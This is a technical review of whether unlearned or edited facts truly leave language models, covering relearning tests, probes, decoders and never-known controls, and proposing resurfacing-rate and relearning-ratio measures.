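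The results depend heavily on whether the facts are independent. In an earlier version of the study, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the unlearned information. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, and after Deeb and Roger removed them, most of the recovery under gradient difference and RIA disappeared.

Some researchers suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make fine-tuned facts easier to remove than pretrained ones. This complicates the whole approach, because a researcher can easily find a model that never learned an invented birthday, but not one that never learned the dates of the twentieth century. The cleanest control therefore exists for facts that models may learn differently from pretrained knowledge.

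### Neurons that hide an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the parts of a model that do the hiding. For each neuron, by which they mean one number in a hidden state, they computed

A = h × ∂P(y | x) / ∂h

where h is the neuron's value and P(y | x) is the probability of the original answer y to the question x. The derivative measures how much that probability changes when h changes slightly. A positive A means that the neuron supports the original answer, and a negative A means that it works against it.

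If unlearning removes an answer, neurons' support for that answer should shrink. In instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Yang and colleagues found that neurons' opposition to the answer usually grew more than the support shrank. They call the neurons responsible for this increase spurious unlearning neurons. Later training that weakens these neurons would allow the original answer to resurface.

They tested this with facts about celebrities, which models know from pretraining. After unlearning, they retrained each model on 10% or 30% of the removed facts and tested it on the others. In a separate run they retrained it on 1,000 ordinary instructions instead. Their own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference that stops the opposition from growing. The table gives the percentage of removed facts that the models answered correctly after retraining, starting from 0%:

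| Method | Llama, 10% | Llama, 30% | Llama, instructions | Qwen, 10% | Qwen, 30% | Qwen, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.42 | 73.33 | 16.71 | 52.63 | 66.67 | 63.64 |
| Gradient difference | 48.13 | 54.76 | 33.33 | 27.78 | 42.86 | 23.33 |
| RMU | 52.63 | 75.53 | 14.29 | 42.11 | 46.67 | 23.81 |
| NPO | 18.33 | 18.75 | 18.62 | 23.33 | 47.91 | 18.18 |
| SSIUU | 14.81 | 14.29 | 13.33 | 4.76 | 29.41 | 13.04 |

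Gradient ascent is gradient difference without the part that protects other text, and NPO is a milder variant of gradient ascent. The most useful comparison is between gradient difference and SSIUU, which differ only in the penalty. Recovery was lower with the penalty in all six columns, as expected if opposing neurons had been suppressing the answers.

These percentages seem to come from small samples. For example, 68.42% is 13 out of 19, and 14.81% is 4 out of 27. Yang and colleagues had no never-known control, and they stopped unlearning when accuracy reached 33%, which suggests that the questions had three options and a model could get about a third of them right by guessing. Gradient ascent's 68% on Llama is well above that, but most of the figures for retraining on ordinary instructions are not.

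### Similar sentences bring answers back

Answers can return even when the retraining data contain none of the removed facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the evidence that this happens because the data share a topic with those facts, as when training on text about Harry Potter brings back removed passages from the books. That evidence came from the BLUR benchmark, where models were trained for one pass through each dataset. The datasets on the closest topics were larger, so the models took more training steps on them. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery at any step, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much as text about the books.

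They then separated topic from sentence form with TOFU, a dataset of questions about 200 invented authors, which they had taught to Llama 2 7B by fine-tuning. They made the model unlearn ten authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. One question asks for the name of the author born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They retrained the model on one of two sets:

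- other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born
- questions that ask for the full names of different authors

The second set was worded more like the test questions, with a similarity of 0.45 against 0.23 for the first, where 1 means identical text. Training on it also restored the names far more consistently. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered nothing, while a few steps on the second restored the names.

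This is surprising because only the first set contains the missing names. That set states the fact in the other order, from the author to the birthplace, and Meng and colleagues needed two separate edits to change a fact in both directions. Guessing can't explain the recovery, because a model that had never learned these authors could hardly produce "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" after reading about somebody else. Most likely, unlearning mostly taught the model not to answer questions of this form. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions into many forms before unlearning, relearning restored far less.

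A relearning test can miss a surviving answer if its training data differ in form from its test questions. Deeb and Roger avoided this by using multiple-choice questions for both training and testing.

### One, two and three steps

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tried the direct kind of relearning, training on the removed text itself. They used a transformer with four layers and about 810,000 weights, trained on single characters until it completed a sentence with a secret, such as a five-digit number, almost without fail. They edited different parts of it to remove the secret and counted the training steps until its probability exceeded 90% again:

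| Part edited | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix of the attention heads | 1 |
| Feed-forward block | 3 |
| Value matrix and feed-forward block | 3 |
| Embedding | 2 |

Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns after one step of training was never removed. A probe supports this, since it could still distinguish the memorised text from a similar one at every stage. The step counts are much weaker evidence. The unedited model had memorised the secret and gave it a probability above 90% before any training, yet the table lists it as needing two steps. If a model that has memorised the secret can need more steps than one that has supposedly lost it, a difference of one or two steps doesn't show what remained.

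The experiment lacks a comparison with a model that never learned the secret. Because the secret is only five characters long, such a model might also learn it in two or three steps, and then the fast return would show only that the training was effective. There is some evidence for this in the embedding results. In another experiment, Rupa and Andy set the embeddings of the secret's characters to zero, and afterwards the model could not recall the secret and the probe could not detect it. If the embedding edit in the table did the same, the secret returned in two steps to a model in which neither test could find it.

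They already had a way to build a suitable control. To test a different method, they had trained a second network on the same sentence openings with a new random ending each time, so it learned the style of the text but never a fixed secret. Counting the steps that network needed to learn the secrets would have given a baseline for the relearning step counts.

One experiment compared the edited model with a network that started from random weights and had never learned the secret. Both were trained only on background text that left out the secret. Over 50 steps, the edited model gave the secret a probability below 0.26%, and the other network stayed below 1.6%. The secret did not resurface, although the probe could still detect the memorised text.

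### A thin layer over an old ability

Researchers can build better controls by training small models from scratch, because they then decide what each model learns. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, trained small transformers to count how often a letter occurs in a string. In one experiment, they trained a model mainly to count the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could give the right answer by counting a as before and adding 1. A model that did this would answer 5 instead of 2 for a string with four a's and two b's.

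Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper. When they fine-tuned with a low learning rate (the size of each training step), deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the model count a again. They also used reverse fine-tuning, which retrains the model on its original task. The model recovered its old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included many strings about b, and in about 3,000 if b had been rare. A comparison model that had learned to count b first, and a only afterwards, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

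They ran a more realistic version with models that write short children's stories. They trained the models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, then used three fine-tuning procedures to stop them from writing twists. The control was a model that had never seen a story with a twist. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist during reverse fine-tuning, for the higher of two learning rates:

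| Model | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering with mix and match | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Never saw twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Only filtering with randomisation reduced twists to the level of the control, so it is the fairest comparison. After 30 steps, that model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, which is why a relearning test has to be brief. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories, and the gap at 30 steps would then be nine stories against five. Jain and colleagues' measurements of training error are stronger evidence. The fine-tuned models' error fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

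### When training destroys stored facts

Recall of facts about particular people can suffer much more. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million weights on invented biographies of 64,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. When they fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the original 64,000 collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the training data helped the model recover some of the loss but did not prevent the initial drop.

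Zucchet and colleagues considered whether the model still stored the facts but could no longer look them up. Attention, which carries the name to the right place and the answer back, hardly changed during fine-tuning. They also reproduced the collapse in recall in a small network without attention, trained to match keys to values. They conclude that training on new people corrupts what the feed-forward blocks have stored.

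Zucchet and colleagues' main measure, however, can make the loss of knowledge look more complete than it is. They compare the model's average error with that of a baseline model that has learned how common each attribute is but nothing about individuals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 equally common birthplaces. The baseline model gives the right one a probability of 1%, an error of −ln 0.01 = 4.61. Another model gives the right birthplace a probability of 90% for half the people and 0.01% for the rest. Its average error is (0.11 + 9.21) / 2 = 4.66, slightly worse than the baseline, although it still predicts the right birthplace for half the people. Zucchet and colleagues do report that some accuracy remained when the error had reached the baseline. In some runs, performance on the people learned earlier even improved again without further training on them.

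They didn't run a relearning test, and other work with invented biographies suggests that one could matter. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's performance on the first set of people also fell sharply during later training, but retraining on half of that set's data restored it. The result held across different numbers of people and tasks and different training settings. A model can't learn random facts about one half of the people from data about the other half, so any recovery on the half left out of retraining must come from knowledge that survived.

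Even so, real loss is more likely for Zucchet and colleagues' biographies than for Jain and colleagues' counting task. Counting is one procedure that serves every string, and the new task could reuse it with a small adjustment. The biographies contain hundreds of thousands of separate facts, none of which helps with the new people, and the model has to store the new facts in the same feed-forward blocks. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned on people the model already knew, performance did not collapse. The learning rate probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, because Zucchet and colleagues' rate was about a seventh of the average rate in pretraining, and the higher of Jain and colleagues' two rates was a tenth.

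Overwriting a single fact falls between these cases. Changing who the model says is US president leaves nearly everything else it knows in place, as a wrapper does. Synthetic documents about an invented world add many new facts, but most concern one claim, so they compete for storage less than biographies of thousands of strangers would. When new biographies destroy an old fact, the model loses the old answer without learning a new one to the same question, so the fact has not been replaced.

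### From deleting to overwriting

An unlearned model can recover an original answer once it no longer suppresses it, but after an overwrite the original answer must also become more likely than the new one. Retraining could therefore strengthen the original answer without making the model output it, just as a challenge in the toy example of SDF could raise Biden's logit and still leave Trump's higher. To detect this, a researcher would need to record the probabilities of the new answer, the original and a third answer during retraining, and compare the changes with those for invented people whose "original" answers the model never learned.

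The attribution method of Yang and colleagues also needs a change. It measures a neuron's effect on the probability of the original answer, and probabilities must add up to 1. A neuron that does nothing except support Trump therefore gets a negative score for Biden, because

∂P(Biden) / ∂z(Trump) = −P(Biden) × P(Trump)

where z(Trump) is Trump's logit. Every successful edit would seem to create neurons that hide the original answer, even if it had also removed everything the model knew about Biden. Measuring the effect on Biden's logit instead would avoid this.

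The RIA results come closest to a relearning test of overwritten facts. Deeb and Roger trained the model on false answers to questions it could answer from pretraining, and at least 88% of its original performance came back. But RIA teaches several wrong answers to each question, so the model doesn't learn a single new answer as it does after an edit or SDF. RIA also lowered accuracy less than the other two methods, which left less to recover. The result makes it unlikely that a modest amount of training on false statements removes a pretrained fact, but it is weak evidence about the effect of training on 40,000 documents that all support the same claim.

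Yoon and colleagues found that unlearned facts return fastest after training on sentences in the same form. This may not hold for edited facts either, since Wen and Zhang found that ROME edits lasted longer when later training used the same short format as the edited prompts.

Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if a model hides each fact in a separate place, because retraining on some facts would then not restore the others. Editing methods such as ROME raise this problem, since ROME computes a separate change for each fact, tied to that subject's key. Restoring the original president of France might leave the edit to the president of the United States intact, and Biden would not return as the answer even if the other layers still favoured him. However, Holmov and colleagues found that a mask trained on some ROME edits also reversed others, so the edits must depend on some shared weights.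 Retraining might therefore reverse other edits too, although a mask deletes those weights outright and a few hundred examples may not change them enough.

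## Criteria for calling an answer replaced

Researchers have proposed several definitions that could distinguish replacing an original answer from only suppressing it. Most come from unlearning, which doesn't install a new answer, so they need adjusting for overwritten facts.

### Success in the output

Editing studies still mostly judge success by efficacy, generalization and locality, as *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) and *MetaKE* (2026) do under these or similar names.

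In the toy calculation for the presidential edit, both models give the new answer to the edited prompt and close paraphrases, although in one of them the unedited layers still favour the answer "Biden". Giving the new answer is therefore necessary for replacement but can't distinguish it from suppression.

### A scale of forgetting

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of unlearning methods, sort the possible outcomes into three levels:

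- **Behavioural suppression:** the model no longer gives the information under ordinary prompts, but its weights may still encode it.
- **Representation-level attenuation:** the information is weaker in the model's internal states, and some of it may be recoverable.
- **True forgetting:** the model's outputs and internal states are equivalent to those of a model trained from scratch without the information.

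The review concludes that none of the methods it covers achieves true forgetting. The middle level of its scale is vague because the review sets no threshold for how much weaker the information must be. The scale also doesn't account for a new answer. A model that never learned that Biden was president would not answer Trump, so an edited model that answers Trump can't be equivalent to it. A fairer comparison is a model that never learned the original answer and then received the same edit.

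A model's level can also depend on how long it was fine-tuned. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable ways to write each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these forms. The models soon almost never wrote the dropped forms, but still interpreted them correctly in context. Their hidden states for dropped and kept forms stayed nearly identical until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps.

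The time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the states diverged was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate would double the first time and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. But their fine-tuning text left out old forms without teaching competing ones, so the times may not carry over to overwritten facts.

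### Information in the hidden states

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes forgetting in terms of mutual information. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A, and it is zero when A and B are independent.

Let C be the text the model has read, R the model's final hidden state, Z the token it writes next, and S the meaning of the correct response. The model computes its logits as WR + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. Suppose that moving R along some direction v raises every logit by almost the same amount. Then the gaps between logits barely change, and neither does the output. Let ε be the largest difference between any logit's change and the common shift when R moves one unit along v.

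Reisizadeh and colleagues write the position of R along v, relative to its average, as μ(S) + ζ. Here μ(S) is the average position for meaning S, and ζ is normally distributed noise with variance τ². They prove two bounds:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ(S)) / τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ(S))

N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. The lower bound is the least information the hidden state can contain about S. The upper bound is the most the output can add to what the text already reveals.

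As an invented example, suppose μ(S) is normal with variance 3, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.1. The hidden state then contains at least ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69 nats of information, or one bit, while the output reveals at most 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 nats, or about 0.04 bits. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing, but the hidden state still contains at least one bit.

The theorem shows that a model can hide information completely from its output, but not that any particular edited model does. It also applies poorly to a single overwritten fact. If the possible answers are a short list of names, μ(S) takes only a few values, so its entropy power is zero and the lower bound establishes only that the information is not negative. The proof also treats ζ as noise independent of the text, whereas a transformer computes R from the text without randomness.

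I(S; R) includes information from clues in the question itself, such as an actress's French name, so only the excess over its value for a model that never learned the answer could count as a remnant.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained a small decoder on the hidden states at each layer to write out the removed answers. They trained on 80% of the removed questions and tested on the rest. On three benchmarks, the decoders recovered substantial information that the models' outputs did not show. In one case, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 wrote the correct year, 2005.

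This test is stronger than a linear probe, but the decoders may have learned some of the answers in their own training. One benchmark has 400 questions about only 20 invented authors, so the test questions probably concerned authors who also appeared in the decoder's training data. Training the same decoder on a model that was never trained on those authors would show how many questions it can answer on its own.

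### Equivalence to a retrained model

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define unlearning as the search for

p(u) = argmin D(p, p\*)

where p\* is the output distribution of a model retrained without the unwanted data, p ranges over the distributions an unlearning method can produce, and D is any measure of distance. A retrained model can still guess correctly, so this standard doesn't penalise an unlearned model for doing the same. But it compares only outputs.

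Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that a model can match a retrained one on every output and still have different internal representations. They tested this on image classifiers that had to forget one class of images. Since no two training runs produce the same network, they used ten retrained classifiers as the reference. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two models arrange the same images in the same way.

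| Model | Accuracy on the removed class (%) | Similarity to retrained models on the removed class |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.65 | 0.580 |
| Another retrained model | 0.00 | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 0.517 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 0.603 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 0.087 |

The unlearning methods SCRUB, SSD and Amnesiac all look perfect by accuracy, yet none scores close to 0.800. A low score shows that a model isn't equivalent to a retrained one, but not that it still encodes the removed class, because the unlearning may have disturbed its internal states. Amnesiac, for example, left the model much less like the retrained ones than it had been before unlearning.

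For an overwritten fact, the corresponding standard is a model pretrained with the new fact. Shankar and colleagues give a condition for exact unlearning that adapts easily. If A is the training procedure, E the edit, D the original training text and D\* the same text with the new fact in place of the old one, the edit is perfect when

Pr(E(A(D))) = Pr(A(D\*))

Both sides are probability distributions over trained models, because training involves chance. Testing this on a large model would take too much computing power. Even with unlimited computing power, a researcher would first have to decide what D\* contains.

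### Is a correct edit well defined?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that the question often has no clear answer. They treat editing as a form of belief revision, a long-standing problem in philosophy, and list 12 open problems. Several bear directly on D\*:

- **Many possible worlds.** If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country. The edit doesn't settle which.
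- **Unknown consequences.** If the moon were made of cheese, nobody could list what else would have to change in the history of the solar system.
- **Background beliefs.** Two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they started from different assumptions, and researchers rarely check a model's assumptions before judging its conclusions.
- **Whose belief it is.** A model trained on text by many authors may imitate many points of view and have no single set of beliefs to edit.

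On this view, a model that still says Jill Biden is the president's wife after an edit may have failed because the editing method was poor, because the model was never good at keeping its answers consistent, or because it was imitating text written while Joe Biden was president.

Hase and colleagues' reply to their own objections is to build a setting in which a comparison model supplies the right answer. They generated 204 million tokens of simple statements about a hypothetical world, in which some facts make others likely. For example, a person's place of education affects the probability of each occupation. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this text and fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by fixed rules, to the same text. For a basic fact such as where somebody studied, it computes

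P(o) = (1 + n(o)) / Σ (1 + n(o′))

where n(o) counts the statements that give answer o and the sum covers all possible answers. An edit counts as a chosen number of extra statements.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten possible schools, the text names a woman's original school 20 times and no other, and an edit to a new school counts as 1,000 statements. The new school then has a probability of 1,001 / 1,030, or about 97%. If 60% of its graduates are politicians and 5% of other people are, the probability that she is a politician should be about 58%. The standard gives an exact probability for her occupation even though the edit doesn't determine it.

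Hase and colleagues then edited the transformer with a rank-one LoRA change. In cases where the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model gave the new answer to the edited prompt 100% of the time but the correct answer to the dependent question 1% of the time.

That 1% depends partly on how Hase and colleagues designed their Bayesian model. It infers a person's occupation only from their place of education, although the training text also states the occupation directly. Someone who had often read that a woman was a film producer could reasonably still believe it after learning that she had attended a different school. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could choose a different Bayesian model for the language model to match. A comparison model therefore gives "correct" a precise meaning, but that meaning depends on design choices that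 researchers have to justify.

SDF requires the same choice. Slocum and colleagues write a description of the altered world partly to settle questions such as whether the year would change length under an inverse cube law of gravity. An SDF model's answers can then be judged against that description.

The objections matter less for deciding whether the original answer is gone, because that requires only a comparison model that never learned the answer rather than a whole alternative world. Building that model still involves choices about which related text to exclude from its training, since a model that never read "Joe Biden is president" could still work out the answer from text about Jill Biden as first lady.

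### Gone and integrated are separate claims

Calling an answer replaced means claiming both that the original is gone (no more recoverable than from a control that never knew it) and that the new one is integrated (used as ordinary knowledge). Either claim can be true without the other. Holmov and colleagues set a high standard for integration, arguing that a rigorous edit should spread to related facts until the model describes a coherent counterfactual world. Belief depth measures how close a model comes to this standard.

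Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birth years is close to a case of removal without integration. Retraining hardly recovered the original years, but the model had learned several wrong years for each person, so it had no single new year to give instead.

A good update to a changed fact integrates the new answer without removing the original. A model that had read a year of news about Trump's second term would name Melania Trump as the president's wife, and it should still answer Biden when asked who was president in 2022. Removing the original answer is the right goal for private or dangerous information, but for an outdated fact it would leave the model worse informed. Test questions need a date so that Biden isn't counted as resurfacing when he is the correct answer.

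In Sutradhar and Roger's measurements, a prompt-conditioned model came close to fully integrating new claims while its original knowledge was only suppressed. It applied the claims to their consequences but abandoned them more often when challenged, so the integration was incomplete.

### A combined test procedure

No single test covers both claims, but a researcher can combine the tests in six steps.

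1. **Check that the model knew the fact.** Ask the unedited model in every wording, language and format that the later tests will use, and keep only the facts it answers correctly and consistently. Suresh and Hariharan found that unedited Llama3-8B already preferred CounterFact's false answer to the true one in 7.8% of cases, and GPT-J in 15.7%. Those facts offer no clear original answer to recover.
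2. **Build the never-known control.** Pair each real subject with an invented one of the same kind, such as Danielle Darrieux with an invented actress who has a French name. Give both the same edit, and treat the real subject's original answer, French, as the invented subject's stand-in original.
3. **Confirm the direct change.** Let the model answer freely, and keep only the edits that produce the new answer. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, MEND and IKE achieved only 0% to 1% success on 1,000 edits under a strict score of this kind.
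4. **Vary the question.** Use new wordings, added context, other languages and multi-hop questions. Record new answers, original answers, third answers and unusable text separately.
5. **Read the internal states.** Apply the same lens or probe to real and invented subjects, then alter the states to find out whether the output depends on what the probe found.
6. **Run a held-out relearning test.** Retrain the model on the original answers for four fifths of the facts, and test the rest.

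In steps 4 to 6, the edited model fails a test if the original answer appears more often for real subjects than its stand-in does for invented ones. Each failure supports a different conclusion:

| Failed test | What the failure supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The edit depends on wording, and the original answer is still available | Whether any use of the new answer is more than recall of the edited sentence |
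| Added context | The context brings back something beyond a copy of its own words | Where in the model the answer comes from |
| Another language | The original answer is still available in that language | Whether the model has a separate copy or the edit depends on its wording |
| Multi-hop question | The new answer is not integrated | Whether the edited fact itself survives, since related facts can supply the answer |
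| Internal states | Information about the original answer remains, and affects the output if altering the states changes the answer | Whether it would ever surface in ordinary use |
| Held-out relearning | The weights kept some original answers | Whether anything short of retraining can reach them |

The multi-hop test needs an additional control, because a model has learned nothing else about an invented actress. A better match is a real actress whose films the model can identify but whose native language it can't.

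Third answers count as a sign of a weak edit, not as resurfacing. If step 3 fails, the edit didn't take hold, so there is no replacement to test.

### Resurfacing rate and relearning ratio

Two measures make the comparison with the control explicit. The resurfacing rate is the share of successful edits for which a test returns the original answer, minus the control's rate:

resurfacing rate = a / n − b / m

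Here n is the number of successful edits to known facts and a the number of those that return the original answer. The control has m successful edits, of which b return the stand-in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that edits succeed for 160 known facts and 150 invented subjects:

| Test | Known facts | Invented subjects | Resurfacing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 8 (5%) | 3 (2%) | 3 points |
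| Prefix containing the original answer | 80 (50%) | 66 (44%) | 6 points |
| Question in Chinese | 48 (30%) | 15 (10%) | 20 points |
| Multi-hop question | 56 (35%) | 18 (12%) | 23 points |

The prefix brings back the original answer most often, but it does so nearly as often for people unknown to the model, so most of these answers are copied. Sampling error for the four differences is about 2, 6, 4 and 5 points, so only the Chinese and multi-hop results are clearly distinguishable from chance.

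Subtraction can also understate survival when the control's rate is high. The prefix produced the stand-in for 44% of invented subjects, so a surviving answer could make a visible difference only in the other 56%. The 6 points are about 11% of that 56%.

The relearning ratio measures how much faster the edited model regains an answer than the control learns it:

relearning ratio = steps needed by the control / steps needed by the edited model

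The researcher trains both the edited model and the control directly on the original answers, or stand-ins, until each gives them reliably, then divides the control's number of training steps by the edited model's. In an invented example, if the control needs 120 steps and the edited model needs 40, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the edited model's weights kept something useful. If the edited model needs 110 steps, the ratio is about 1.1, and there is little sign that anything remains. A ratio below 1 may only mean that the edited model is damaged and learns more slowly, so it doesn't show especially thorough removal.

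*Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an older measure, the Anamnesis Index, whose scale runs in the opposite direction. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a value far below 1 indicates that information remains. A ratio of 3 would correspond to an index of about one third.

The ratio doesn't work for the held-out test in step 6. The control can't learn an invented person's mother tongue from other people's mother tongues, so it might never reach the target, and the ratio would then have no finite value. The resurfacing rate can be used for this test instead. If 24 of 32 held-out facts return to the original answer after a fixed number of steps, compared with 6 of 30 stand-ins, the rate is 75% − 20% = 55 percentage points.

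Without a control, a relearning test can be badly misleading, as results for image classifiers show. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports tests of relearning methods on classifiers retrained without one class of images. One method, PRA, raised accuracy on that class from 0% to between 39% and 86%, depending on which class was left out. None of this gain could be a remnant, because the classifiers had never learned the class.

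### Why passing every test doesn't prove absence

If none of 160 edits returns the original answer under a test, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing more edits would lower this limit, but not to zero. The limit also applies only to the kind of question tested. A model could in principle give the original answer only after one particular string of characters, and no practical set of prompts would be certain to include it.

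A model can also pass one kind of test and fail another. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained models to defeat the best decoder they could build, a method they call PARS. In the example with the year 2005, the decoder recovered nothing useful. Yet after brief retraining on a small part of the removed news articles, the PARS model's score for repeating them word for word rose from 0.9 to 26.8, compared with 56.3 before unlearning. Some of the increase may be new learning, since their results table has no never-known control, but the decoder's failure did not establish that the articles were gone from the model.

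Yong and colleagues build this asymmetry into their decision rule. They compare the unlearned model's similarity scores with the range found among retrained models, using 10,000 random resamplings. They report an inconsistency if the scores fall outside that range in at least 95% of resamplings, and no detectable sign of one if the scores do so in at most 5%. They state that the second result does not certify complete forgetting. With the same caution, after a clean run on an overwritten fact, a researcher can report that these tests recovered the original answer no more often than they did for subjects the model never knew, together with the smallest difference the sample could have detected.
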